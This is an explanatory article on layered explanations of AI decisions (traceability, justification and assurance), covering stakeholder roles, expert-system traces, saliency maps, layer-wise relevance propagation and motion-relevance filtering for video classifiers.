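# Layered explanations of AI decisions: traceability, justification and assurance

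## Who asks an AI system for an explanation, and why

Explainable AI is the branch of AI research that tries to give people reasons for what an AI system does. An explanation may describe what happened inside the system, show why an output suits the case at hand, or give grounds for relying on the system more generally. A layered explanation combines all three. Preece, Harborne and colleagues at Cardiff University and IBM proposed layered explanations in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018), after concluding that the people who ask an AI system "why?" belong to distinct groups with different needs.

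A refused loan, one of six cases in *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018), shows how reasons for asking differ. A bank turns down an applicant after using a machine learning model, a program that derives its behaviour from past data, to estimate how likely the applicant is to default. The engineer who built the model wants to know which facts in the file produced the estimate, in case a misread field or a bad batch of training data needs fixing. The clerk who deals with the applicant wants to know whether the model received the right information and what to tell the applicant. The applicant wants to know why the bank refused and what would change its decision. An auditor who arrives a year later wants to know whether the bank treats comparable applicants alike, and needs the explanation the system would have given on the day of the decision.

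Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, give a similar example, in which a self-driving car hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer asks how the car interpreted its inputs, the passenger needs to hear that it was avoiding a death, and a court looks for the rules behind the decision to assign responsibility for the damage. They claim that an explanation that serves one of these people is useless to the others. That is probably too strong, since a court might well want the developer's explanation too. They also argue from examples and don't test the claim on anyone. The milder claim that one explanation seldom suits everybody has a long history.

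### What expert systems could print

An expert system is a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules and applies them to a case. MYCIN, which a Stanford group developed in the 1970s, advised on diagnosing and treating infections. One of its rules was that if an organism is Gram-negative (a laboratory stain result) and spherical, there is strongly suggestive evidence (weighted 0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. The program worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism, to the rules that could achieve it, and then to the facts those rules required.

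Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, describe how MYCIN recorded its goals, the rules it tried and whether they succeeded. It kept these in a tree that the doctor could explore with two commands, WHY and HOW. In one session, the doctor types WHY when prompted to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The program prints the rule it is trying to apply: given three findings about the organism, an infection from outside hospital would point to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. A second WHY moves up the tree to the goal of naming the organism, and HOW moves down. When the doctor asks how the program established that the organism is Gram-negative, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

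MYCIN's explanation facility began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by MYCIN's builders, Edward Shortliffe first added a command that displayed the current rule in LISP, a programming language. The group then realised that an English version would give physicians a partial justification for the question on the screen. The same trace therefore served both developers and physicians, and it had drawbacks for both.

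MYCIN's builders did find the explanations useful in debugging. But the hardest faults came from unexpected interactions among rules, and Preece (2018) recounts in *Asking 'Why' in AI* that a list of the rules that had fired was of limited value for these faults. Longer chains of rules were also harder to follow, and the explanations did not cover some parts of the program that lay outside the rules, such as the code that drew up drug recommendations.

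Physicians had a different difficulty. Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* reproduces a trace from a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. For a patient with myxedema, a thyroid condition, the program reported that it had added myxedema to one list, removed it from another, set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, and added myxedema to a third list. Three of the four steps are bookkeeping. A physician needs to know that this patient should get a smaller dose, but has to infer that from the number.

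The program did not contain the reasons for its steps, so better wording would not have fixed this. Swartout compares it to a cook who bakes a good cake without knowing why the recipe calls for baking powder. In informal trials in 1979, one user asked why the program called for a temporary reduction in the dose. Swartout had to explain that the patient was due for surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, describes the same problem when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule bars tetracycline for patients under eight but does not include the reason, which is that the drug deposits in developing bone and blackens the permanent teeth. MYCIN also could not explain the order of its questions, which often depended on the order in which people had entered the rules.

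Researchers now call an explanation faithful to the degree that it reflects what caused the output. MYCIN's traces were highly faithful, since each line corresponded to a step the program had carried out. They could still leave a physician with no reason to think the step was a good one.

In *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, Wallis and Shortliffe tried to add the missing reasons and fit them to the reader. They scored every concept in a causal chain for complexity, and users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. A user at level 3 who asked how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones got two steps: the gland raises calcium in the blood, and the calcium causes stones. A request for more detail produced four steps, adding the breakdown of bone and the calcium in the urine. The prototype resembles the layered scheme in that each person draws a suitable part from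 a common store, but it varied only the depth of a single causal account. Preece and colleagues note that stronger methods of explanation came too late to have much influence, because the boom in expert systems was by then effectively over.

### Explanations for neural networks

The AI revival of the 2010s relied on neural networks, which have no explicit rules to print. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons, and training sets the strengths, or weights, of the connections between them. Preece observes that a trace of rules might or might not help a reader, but connection weights are unlikely to inform anyone. Preece and colleagues saw "no prospect" of intelligible reasoning traces at the level of individual neurons.

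That judgement now needs qualifying. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced some behaviours of language models through individual neurons and found that about a hundred of them were enough to control how a model handled subject–verb agreement. Such results cover narrow tasks, however, and in late 2025 the interpretability team that publishes Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* wrote that nobody really knows how large language models work internally.

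Researchers developed two kinds of substitutes for a readable trace. A transparency-based explanation draws on the model's inner workings. For example, a method can follow a traffic classifier's output back through the layers to the pixels that contributed most. A post-hoc explanation comes after the output and does not draw on the model's inner states. For example, an engineer can present the classification alongside two training photographs that the classifier scored as slightly less and slightly more congested.

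A saliency map is a picture that marks the parts of an input that mattered most to the output, and it can be either transparency-based or post-hoc. Preece and colleagues show one for a road scene, with red patches over the regions that counted most towards "congested". They made it with LIME, a popular tool that fits a simple approximation to the model's behaviour around one input, so by their own definition the map is not transparency-based. A reader could not tell this from the picture, and they stress that anyone who shows such a map to users should say that it is an approximation. The boundary between the two kinds is partly a convention. Preece, in a paper he wrote alone the same year, classed heat maps of this sort as technically post-hoc because they are visualisations, but with his colleagues he counted those that draw on a network's activations as transparency-based.

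A faithful saliency map can expose a bad decision. Gilpin and colleagues mention maps for cancer images that may highlight the name of the hospital, which shows that the model is relying on the wrong thing. A map that looks plausible is more dangerous, because people readily accept what confirms their expectations. Preece and colleagues therefore wanted counterfactuals alongside the map. A counterfactual is a changed input that shows whether the output changes as it should. For example, a tester can raise the refused applicant's income, leave the rest of the file alone, and see whether the score improves.

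The software engineering terms verification and validation help match these techniques to the people who want them. Verification means checking that a system works as its developers intended, for example that the loan model computes its score correctly. Validation means checking that the system suits its purpose, for example that the score is a fair basis for lending. Preece and colleagues associate verification mainly with transparency-based explanations, because it depends on how the system works. They find post-hoc explanations often useful for validation, which concerns what the system does.

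### Six roles and four communities

Tomsett and colleagues sort people by their relation to a particular system. They use "explanation" narrowly, for information about the reasons for an output, and "transparency" for information about the system's internal workings and training data. Applied to the loan, their six roles look like this:

| Role | In the loan case | Main concern | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
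| Creator | Engineers and the firm that owns the system | How to improve accuracy, fairness or safety | Explanation and transparency |
| Operator | Staff who deal with applicants | Whether the input is right and what to pass on | Explanation; sometimes transparency |
| Executor | Senior staff who set the lending rule | Whether the decision is a good one | Explanation |
| Decision-subject | The applicant | Why the bank refused, and how to challenge or change that | Explanation; sometimes transparency |
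| Data-subject | Earlier applicants whose records trained the model | How their data affects other people's results | Transparency |
| Examiner | Regulator or ombudsman | Whether the system complies with the rules | Explanation and transparency |

One person can hold several roles. Someone who plans a drive on a phone is operator, executor and decision-subject at once. The roles can also conflict. An applicant who learns more about the score can game it more easily, which gives the lender a motive to say less. Examiners also impose a practical burden, because the bank must either store each explanation with its decision or be able to regenerate an identical one later. That could be very expensive for a model that keeps learning.

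The six roles came out of discussions of scenarios and earlier literature. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) studied practitioners in industry and arrived at three: builders, breakers (who probe a model for faults) and consumers. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) objects to both lists because a role mixes up what people know with what they need. "Executor" can cover both a doctor choosing a treatment and a patient deciding whether to accept it, although the two need very different explanations. Tomsett and colleagues had themselves disagreed about which of the two was the executor. People's needs also change as they get used to a system, and some needs, such as finding out whether a model is biased, are common to every role. Suresh and colleagues therefore describe knowledge and needs separately. Theirs is a fair criticism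 of any scheme that assigns one type of explanation to one type of person.

The same five researchers who drew up the six roles then regrouped the field by motive, in the paper that introduced layered explanations. Preece and colleagues distinguish four communities:

- Developers build applications and want explanations for testing and debugging.
- Theorists want to understand how neural networks work and where their limits lie.
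- Ethicists, who include lawyers, journalists and policymakers as well as computer scientists, want assurance that a system is fair and accountable.
- Users want help in deciding whether to act on an output, and in justifying what they do. For an insurer's pricing tool, this group takes in the employee who runs it, the company's director and the clients.

Preece and colleagues held that developers and theorists focus on verification and so prefer transparency-based explanations, while users and ethicists focus on validation and value post-hoc explanations, especially explanations by example. They conceded that they might be overgeneralising. They doubted that saliency maps would suit users and ethicists, because many of the methods that produce them are unstable, and because a map that highlights nothing meaningful can make a system look alien and so reduce trust in it.

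They did not test this matching of communities to explanations, and it fits poorly with their earlier work. They say the ethicists' motives are closest to those of examiners, creators, data-subjects and decision-subjects. But the earlier paper concluded that examiners and creators need transparency as well as explanation, and that data-subjects benefit from transparency alone. An auditor who sees only post-hoc explanations cannot check them against what the model computed.

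### Tested and untested cases

Most of these techniques explain one output at a time. Preece and colleagues used knowns and unknowns to describe the limits of such explanations. For the loan model, the *known knowns* are the past applications that engineers used for training and testing. Engineers can measure accuracy on these, and transparency-based methods can trace how the details of an application led to its score. The *known unknowns* are the future applications that the bank intends the model to judge, and test accuracy only estimates performance on them. *Unknown knowns* are facts that people know but the system lacks, such as that the bank's old lending records reflect a prejudice against one district. Validation is the way to uncover these. *Unknown unknowns* are situations that nobody foresaw.

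A saliency map for a tested application describes how the model handled that application, but the next one may differ, even very slightly, in a way that no test covered. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered minimally to fool a model, succeed because a model learns its boundaries between categories from a limited sample of cases. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, would cover cases outside the sample, but Preece and colleagues regarded it as an open question how to specify the intended behaviour of a deep neural network at all. Relying on the model in untested cases requires a broader body of evidence, which engineers may organise as an assurance case, a structured argument that a system meets a stated goal.

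## The three-layer explanation object

A developer who wants to trace one output and an auditor who wants evidence about untested cases could simply receive separate explanations. Preece and colleagues considered that option and proposed a single package instead, the explanation object. It holds the information that all the communities need, and each recipient takes out the relevant part. The idea resembles an object in programming, which bundles related data with small functions, called accessor methods, that each return one piece of it. The explanation object has three layers:

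| Layer | Contents | Links to | Claim it supports | Main recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Transparency-based "bindings" to the model's internal states | The model | The system "did the thing right" | Developers and theorists |
| Justification | Post-hoc representations of how features of the input relate in meaning to the output | Traceability | The system "did the right thing" | Developers and users |
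| Assurance | Post-hoc representations that refer explicitly to a policy or an ontology | Justification | The system "does the right thing" | Users and ethicists |

An ontology is a formal description of the concepts in a field and how they relate, for example that gorillas and humans are both apes but nothing is both a gorilla and a human.

One of the three claims can hold while another fails. The loan model might compute an applicant's score exactly as its engineers intended and still wrongly refuse someone who would have repaid. It might also reach the right decision by mistake, approving a reliable applicant only because it misread a field. Even a model that computes one applicant's score correctly and makes the right decision may still treat others badly. Assurance therefore concerns the system's behaviour in general, or, as Preece and colleagues put it, "in more global terms" than justification.

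The traceability layer ensures that the object is not entirely a post-hoc rationalisation. The justification and assurance layers can each use several media, such as text beside an image. Developers receive both traceability and justification, and users receive both justification and assurance, so each pair of neighbouring layers shares an audience that has a reason to notice when the two conflict.

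A year later, Preece and Cerutti (2019) repeated the definition almost word for word for a military audience in *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations*. They kept the object, the three layers and the links, but dropped the list of recipients for each layer, the phrase "in more global terms" and the original example. They also traced the scheme to the six roles of Tomsett and colleagues instead of the four communities, without assigning any role to a layer. In the 2019 version, almost the only sign that assurance extends beyond the decision at hand is the tense of one verb, "does" instead of "did". *An Experimentation Platform for Explainable Coalition Situational Understanding* (Barrett-Powell, Furby and colleagues, 2020), from the same group, summarises layered explanations as information for verification and validation and omits assurance.

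### The wildlife example

Preece and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a wildlife monitoring system that classifies an image as "gorilla", and give one line for each layer. The right-hand column below adds invented details for a reserve where rangers count gorillas in photos from automatic cameras.

| Part of the object | In the 2018 paper | Invented for illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The label "gorilla" | Photo 0417, with a score of 0.94 |
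| Traceability | A saliency map of the input features behind the label | Strong red on the brow and shoulders, and also on a wooden feeding platform |
| Link from justification to traceability | Required, but in no particular form | Each annotation stores the region of the map that it describes |
| Justification | Annotations that name the salient gorilla features | "Heavy brow ridge"; "black fur on shoulders" |
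| Link from assurance to justification | Required, but in no particular form | Each test photo has a note of the annotated features it shares with photo 0417 |
| Assurance | Counterfactual images of humans that the system does not label "gorilla" | 400 photos of rangers and visitors, some crouching or in dark coats, with no "gorilla" labels |

In this version, a developer who opens the map and the annotations together sees that no annotation covers the red patch on the platform. Gorillas in the reserve feed there, so the classifier may have learned to associate the platform with the animal. The developer can check this by running the classifier on photos of an empty platform. A theorist who studies how networks represent faces mainly uses the relevance values behind the map. A ranger deciding whether to count the sighting compares the two annotations with the photo, and perhaps checks the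 test results to see whether a crouching colleague could have triggered the label. An ethicist looks first at the photos of humans and wants to know who is in them.

The ethicist has good reason to ask, because in 2015 Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas. Eight years later, technology companies still feared repeating the mistake, according to The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023). Preece and colleagues do not mention the episode, but it probably explains why they chose humans as the contrast. A set of 400 photos with few dark-skinned people would not test for this failure, the best-known of its kind.

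### Why the layers need links

The three layers of the gorilla object could easily come from three different tools, and without links between them they would be unrelated explanations. Preece and colleagues mention one method that uses background knowledge of a subject to train a system to write explanations around the meaningful features of an image. Such a system might produce "heavy brow ridge and black fur" for almost any photo of a gorilla, including one that the classifier had labelled because of the feeding platform. The text would describe the animal correctly but give the wrong reason for the label, and only a comparison with the map would expose the error. Unlinked test results could also mislead, since they might come from an earlier version of the classifier or from photos unrelated to the features in the annotations.

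Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, make a similar argument about the parts of a model. They break a model into pieces and require a hypothesis about what each piece does, with evidence that the hypothesis is correct. Suppose that one piece of a medical model computes a risk factor from age and another computes one from blood pressure. For a patient whose two factors are 2 and 3, the model outputs 5 if it adds them and 6 if it multiplies them, and even a perfect explanation of both pieces does not show which it does. Merry and colleagues write that "composition itself requires explanation," and they require a separate hypothesis, with its own evidence, for every point where pieces combine. They were not discussing layered explanations, but the same reasoning applies to a link between two layers, which is a separate claim and needs its own support.

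Their account also clarifies how traceability and justification fit together. They argue that a list of important features is not an explanation by itself, because it contains no claim about what the model does, though it can be evidence for such a claim. The same applies to a saliency map. The annotation "heavy brow ridge" is the claim that the model relied on the brow, and the map is part of the evidence for it. A ranger can understand the claim and leave the evidence to a developer. Merry and colleagues compare this to a patient who understands that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by slowing a racing heart but hasn't read the clinical trials.

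Preece and colleagues give no test for the links. They do not even specify whether "linked" means that software computes one layer from another or just stores a pointer between them. For the gorilla object, reasonable checks would include the following:

- **Model and map.** Masking the regions that the map marks should lower the gorilla score more than masking other regions of the same size.
- **Map and annotations.** Every annotation should fall on a marked region, and every strongly marked region should have an annotation. The feeding platform fails this check. Editing a named feature out of the photo should also change the score.
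- **Annotations and test photos.** Some of the people in the photos should share features with the gorilla, such as dark shoulders or a crouching posture, because photos of people who share none of them reveal little about this decision. The results must also come from the version of the classifier that labelled photo 0417.

*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) suggests another experiment that would suit the annotations. A tester looks for two situations in which the system behaves differently, although its explanation cites only features that both share. If a second photo shows the same brow ridge and black fur but is labelled "chimpanzee", the annotations have left out whatever made the difference.

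The program described in *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) automates one check of this kind. It generates explanations of diabetes and stroke predictions for clinicians, patients and data scientists. For each case, it records the evidence in an "ExplanationCard" that later steps cannot alter. The card contains the prediction, the patient's details and SHAP values, which estimate how far each input pushed the score up or down. One language model plans the text for a given reader, another writes it, and a third compares the draft with the card. In one stroke case, the draft for the patient listed hypertension and gender among the reasons for a positive prediction, although both had negative SHAP values, meaning they had lowered the score. The third model detected the error and returned the draft for correction.

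The card closely resembles the explanation object because several audiences draw on one fixed store, but it covers only the justification layer. Musicco and colleagues treat SHAP as a post-hoc method, so a text can match the card perfectly even when the card misrepresents the model. The card also holds no evidence about the model's general reliability. The shared store did not help every audience equally. Judges preferred the program's texts for clinicians and patients to those of all eleven alternatives, but for data scientists a single prompt that named the audience did better.

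The links matter most to people who never look at them. In *LEx* (2021), a different scheme that also uses the word "layers", if an explanation is too sensitive to give someone, every layer above it is ruled out too. For example, advice on what to do next builds on a counterfactual, so if the counterfactual would be insensitive, the advice would be too. The explanation object has no such rule, and a ranger may read the annotations without opening the map. If the map is wrong, the annotations lose their support, and the ranger has no way of knowing.

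### Two weaknesses in the definition

Traceability and justification concern photo 0417, while assurance concerns the classifier, so the evidence from the 400 photos of humans applies equally to every decision the classifier makes. A reserve with a million photos would have to copy that evidence into a million objects or select the part relevant to each one. After the classifier is retrained, the older objects also contain evidence about a model that is no longer in use. This suits an auditor who wants the original record, but it doesn't help a ranger decide whether to trust the camera now.

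A more serious difficulty is that general evidence supports a particular decision only if the decision resembles the cases that were tested. Tests on four hundred daylight photos provide little evidence about an infrared image taken at night, and the definition has no place to record this limit. Winikoff and colleagues include a suitable item in their scoresheet, the scope of generalisation. In their example, salary decides a loan application only while certain other factors stay within a given range. Such an entry would make the link between justification and assurance more specific. An explanation can reasonably combine the two scopes. Winikoff and colleagues cite interviews in which people wanted both general and case-by-case explanations, and found that it can help when the general ones refer to particular cases.

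The general evidence could also be stored outside the object. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) proposes a lasting record of what people have learned about a model, which they can use to derive explanations for different stakeholders. The object for photo 0417 could then point to the record as it stood on the day of the decision, which would avoid copying the evidence and make stale evidence easy to spot.

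The other weakness is that the wildlife example doesn't meet the definition of assurance, which requires explicit reference to a policy or ontology. The example offers only images of humans. A recipient can guess that the system must not label people as animals, but can't tell how many errors the policy allows, whom the test photos should include, or whether the policy also covers the label "chimpanzee". A classifier that never used the label "gorilla" would pass the test. A written policy could rule that out by also requiring the system to find most of the gorillas.

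The images are also counterfactuals only in a loose sense, because they are photos of something else, not altered versions of photo 0417. Preece and colleagues also want counterfactuals in the lower layers, alongside saliency maps, so they are not specific to assurance. The 2019 example, about a crowd in a marketplace, again fills the assurance layer with counterfactuals and cites no policy. So neither paper contains an example that meets its own definition of assurance. An example that met it would state the rule, cite the ontology's entry that no human is a gorilla, and present the 400 photos as evidence that the classifier follows the rule.

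### Other ways to divide an explanation

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, divides explanations by subject. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* sets out six types:

- *rationale*: the reasons for a decision, in plain language;
- *responsibility*: who develops and manages the system, and whom to contact for a human review;
- *data*: what data went into the decision and into training the model;
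- *fairness*: the steps taken against bias, and whether this person received equitable treatment;
- *safety and performance*: the accuracy, reliability, security and robustness of the system;
- *impact*: the effects on the individual and on society.

A refused loan applicant who wants to challenge the bank needs to know who will review the decision and which data the bank used. The three layers have no obvious place for either, or for the consequences of the decision. The ICO also splits each explanation type into a process-based part, about how an organisation designs and runs the system, and an outcome-based part, about a particular decision. This handles the problem of scope better than the layers do. Under fairness, for example, the bank would describe its general measures against bias and, separately, how it treated applicants similar to this one. But the ICO's rationale type combines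 how the model's variables produced the output with what that means in everyday terms, which the layers keep separate. The ICO wants organisations to translate the first into the second, but does not ask them to preserve a link that an examiner could follow back.

*The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) starts from what a person needs to know to do a job. Situation awareness, a concept from the study of pilots and other operators, means perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Explanations based on it tell a user what the system did, why it did it, and what it would do next or in other circumstances. Sanneman and Shah present their framework as independent of people's roles, unlike the work of Preece and colleagues, which they class as role-based. Designers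 work out what a user needs to know by listing the user's goals, the decisions each goal involves, and the information each decision requires. They can test whether the explanations worked by freezing a simulation at random moments and questioning the user. A ranger might have to say which label the camera has just assigned, why, and what it would do with a photo of a person at dusk.

Preece and colleagues don't offer a procedure for working out needs or a test of understanding, but their scheme is stricter about where an explanation comes from. Sanneman and Shah group LIME's approximations and saliency maps at the level of "why", so a user who learned a plausible but false account could score well on their test if the questions were based on the same account. They also have no equivalent of the policy that assurance requires.

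*Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) presents the framework that superficially most resembles the three layers. Its algorithmic level draws on the model and on knowledge of the field, its human-centred level lets users question and refine the explanation, and its social level addresses the public with help from language models. Each level builds on the one below. In a loan example, a credit score of 580 (SHAP value −0.35), an income of $28,000 (−0.25) and debts of $10,000 (−0.15) count against the applicant, while their employment record helps slightly (+0.10). GPT-4 turns these numbers into a paragraph and answers questions about it.

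Dialogue adds to the explanation object, which only gives recipients information that someone has already put in it. The same example shows the risk of dialogue without a firm link to the model. When the applicant asks about a higher income, GPT-4 replies that at around $50,000 the contribution of income might move to zero or above, and then offers to run a simulation, which suggests that the figure did not come from one. The social level also cannot replace assurance. It aims at public understanding and legitimacy, and in the loan examples it is only the ability to hold a conversation, which is not evidence that the lending model is reliable. Bello and colleagues call their framework a conceptual foundation that still needs empirical validation.

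The scoresheet by Winikoff and colleagues is a form for assessing how well a system can explain itself. It covers general explanations of how the system works and how well it performs, as well as several kinds of question about particular cases, including "why not?" and "what if?". Assessors must also judge veracity, meaning whether explanations match the system's actual reasons, and record the basis for their judgement. Preece and colleagues omit this check. When Winikoff and colleagues scored six systems, ChatGPT scored well for the range of questions it could answer about its travel recommendations, but they found no information on any steps to make those answers reflect its real reasons. By contrast, a service robot's planning system had logs that were a reliable source for explanations, but developers had to assemble those explanations by hand.

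The scoresheet does not assign explanations to stakeholders, because the interview research found that people move between roles. It does not link general explanations to particular ones or refer to policy, so a system could get every tick even if its explanations were separate documents. So far, only Winikoff and colleagues have used it.

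## Traceability: tying the explanation to the network's internal states

The traceability layer of the gorilla object is a saliency map, which must be computed from the network's internal states. Preece and colleagues gave deep Taylor decomposition as an example of the transparency-based methods this layer requires. For the crowd in the marketplace, Preece and Cerutti suggested a video technique based on deep Taylor decomposition. Both methods are forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a network's output back to the pixels.

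### Passing the score backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a classifier's score for a label among the pixels of the image. Each pixel's share, called its relevance, is positive if the pixel is evidence for the label and negative if it is evidence against it. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* and required the relevances in each layer to add up to the score.

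The network first classifies the image as usual. Each neuron multiplies the activation (output) of every neuron that feeds it by the weight of the connection and adds up the products. It then typically outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. LRP starts from the output neuron, whose relevance is the score itself, and works back one layer at a time. At each neuron, it divides the relevance among the inputs in proportion to their contributions to the total. The share that neuron *i* receives from neuron *k* is:

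Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Here Rₖ is the relevance of neuron *k*, aᵢ is the activation of neuron *i*, wᵢₖ is the weight of the connection from *i* to *k*, and the sum covers every neuron *h* that feeds *k*.

Suppose a neuron has two inputs and no bias (a constant that some neurons add to the total). The inputs have activations of 2 and 1, and their connections have weights of 1 and 3, so they contribute 2 × 1 = 2 and 1 × 3 = 3, for a total of 5. If the neuron's relevance is also 5, the inputs receive 2 and 3. The less active input gets the larger share because its connection is stronger. If an input feeds several neurons, its relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from them. The procedure repeats until it reaches the pixels.

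The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If the second weight were −1.9, the contributions would be 2 and −1.9, with a total of only 0.1, and the inputs would receive relevances of 100 and −95. These still add up to 5, but they greatly exaggerate the importance of both inputs. A common remedy, the ε-rule, adds a constant to the size of the total before dividing. With a constant of 1, the inputs receive about 9.1 and −8.6, which add up to roughly 0.5, so most of the relevance is lost. Another remedy, the αβ-rule, distributes relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions. Engineers often combine these rules. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* describes a tissue classifier explained with the ε-rule in the final layer and the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers,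 which detect local patterns. Two developers who choose different rules can produce different maps from the same network and photo.

A map can conserve total relevance and still be incorrect. Bach and colleagues themselves gave a rule that conserves relevance but makes every input count in favour of whatever the classifier decided. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* that giving every pixel the same relevance would also satisfy conservation and some other proposed requirements.

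Relevance differs from sensitivity, which is how much the score would change if an input changed slightly. Samek, Arras and colleagues illustrate this in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. An input's contribution is its weight times its value, while the score's sensitivity to that input is the weight alone. If the loan model were linear, debt would contribute nothing to the score of an applicant who had none, even if the score were highly sensitive to debt.

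Some functions don't divide neatly into a contribution from each input. Samek and colleagues give the example of *x* × *y*, where each input matters only in combination with the other. This is one reason to work through a deep network layer by layer instead of approximating it all in one step. Deep Taylor decomposition does this by approximating each neuron with a linear function near a chosen reference point.

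### Why LIME does not qualify

LIME can also produce a map for photo 0417, but it uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs, not its internal states. It makes many copies of the photo with different patches hidden and records the classifier's score for each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum that predicts the score from which patches are visible, and the weights become the map. Samek and colleagues note that this method works for any model, but that the result may depend on the sample of altered copies.

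LIME doesn't use a network's activations or connection weights. If two networks gave identical scores for the same altered copies but computed them differently, LIME would produce the same map for both, while LRP could produce two different maps. LIME therefore can't provide the traceability layer, and Preece and colleagues used it for their road scene only to show what saliency maps look like. An earlier taxonomy that Winikoff and colleagues review also distinguishes between explanations that come from the model itself and those that come from a surrogate.

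A map can break this rule and still be accurate, because the rule concerns only where the map comes from. For example, a LIME map might correctly predict that hiding the feeding platform would lower the gorilla score. Researchers also differ on what counts as post-hoc. Samek and colleagues include LRP itself, because it explains a network that has already finished training.

### Separating motion from appearance

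A network that recognises activities in video often takes a short stack of frames as one block, with time as a third dimension alongside height and width. LRP can handle such a block, but the resulting map doesn't separate motion from appearance. If the map marks a tennis ball, a viewer can't tell whether the ball mattered because of how it looked or how it moved.

In *Discriminating Spatial and Temporal Relevance in Deep Taylor Decompositions*, Hiley, Taylor and colleagues (2019) tried to separate spatial from temporal relevance. They repeated a single video frame until it filled the block, computed a relevance map for this motionless clip, and subtracted it from the map for the original. The remainder should be the relevance due to motion. In a video of a man doing pull-ups, this relevance lay mainly on his head and the core of his body at the highest and lowest points of the exercise.

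The frozen clips also changed the classifier's decision. It labelled one clip as wall push-ups, one as golf swing and two as clean and jerk, a weightlifting move. Subtracting a map for one decision from a map for another gives only a rough answer, and the researchers described their method as an approximation. In their next paper, they added that frozen clips are unlike anything the model has seen, so explanations based on them are not faithful.

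*Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models* (Hiley, Preece and colleagues, 2020) replaced freezing with a filter called selective relevance. The method starts with an ordinary relevance map for the whole clip. It measures how sharply the relevance of each position changes between neighbouring frames by applying a standard edge-detection filter across time instead of space. It then keeps the positions where the change exceeds a threshold and removes the rest. Because the method measures changes in relevance, not in the video, a passing car that never mattered to the classifier should not appear in the filtered map.

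They tested the filter on 1,010 videos from UCF-101, a collection of human activities such as javelin throwing and juggling. The classifier was 74% accurate, well below the best classifiers of the time. Nobody knows what the correct maps are, so in their place they used optical flow, an estimate of how pixels move from one frame to the next. They defined precision as the percentage of marked positions where the flow showed motion.

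The filter can be added to any map of this kind, and the paper compares several. GradCAM uses the network's last convolutional layer to mark broad regions. Guided backpropagation marks fine detail by passing back only positive signals. Guided GradCAM multiplies the two maps together.

| Method | Precision before filtering | Precision after | Marked positions kept | Relevance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
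| Deep Taylor | 27.8% | 41.1% | 7.7% | 10.5% |
| GradCAM | 28.2% | 36.1% | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| Guided GradCAM | 42.9% | 45.8% | 41.9% | 36.9% |
| Guided backpropagation | 47.5% | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The filter added a millisecond or less per clip, so it is fast enough for live video. For GradCAM and Guided GradCAM, though, it often removed too much, and many frames had nothing left.

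Hiley and colleagues concluded from the deep Taylor and GradCAM results that around 90% of the information the classifier treated as relevant was probably static context, such as trees or water. That figure depends partly on the threshold, which they set at four standard deviations. A higher threshold would have made the classifier appear more dependent on context.

Precision is also a weak test of traceability because it compares the map with the video, not with the network. A copy of the optical flow would score 100% without using the network. The filter can also mistake appearance for motion. If a classifier recognised juggling purely from the look of the balls, the relevance would still move with the balls, and the filter would count it as motion. The frozen clips have faults, but they do show how the network responds when the motion is removed.

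Hiley and colleagues argued that the filtered maps would be easier for people to understand, but they didn't test this on anyone. They used live maps from a webcam to debug their system, and reported that these quickly revealed the model's strengths and weaknesses.

The group then extended the approach to sound. *VADR* (Taylor, Hiley and colleagues, 2020) produced separate maps for the video and audio inputs of networks that combine them, to show which input contributed more to a decision and which parts of each mattered. *SAVR* (Hiley, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated selective relevance in real time on videos with soundtracks, and Barrett-Powell and colleagues built the technique into a surveillance platform.

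*Real-Time Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a summary from DAIS ITA, the UK–US research programme behind this work, shows the filter applied to an explosion. The filter marked the origin of the blast and parts of the leading edge of the debris cloud as motion, and other debris as appearance. DAIS ITA also suggests that using several senses guards against deception, since an attacker would have to fake both picture and sound and make the false explanation plausible. This is reasonable, but the summary reports no test of it and rates the technology at readiness level 3 to 4, an early stage of development.

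### Does the map depend on what the network learned?

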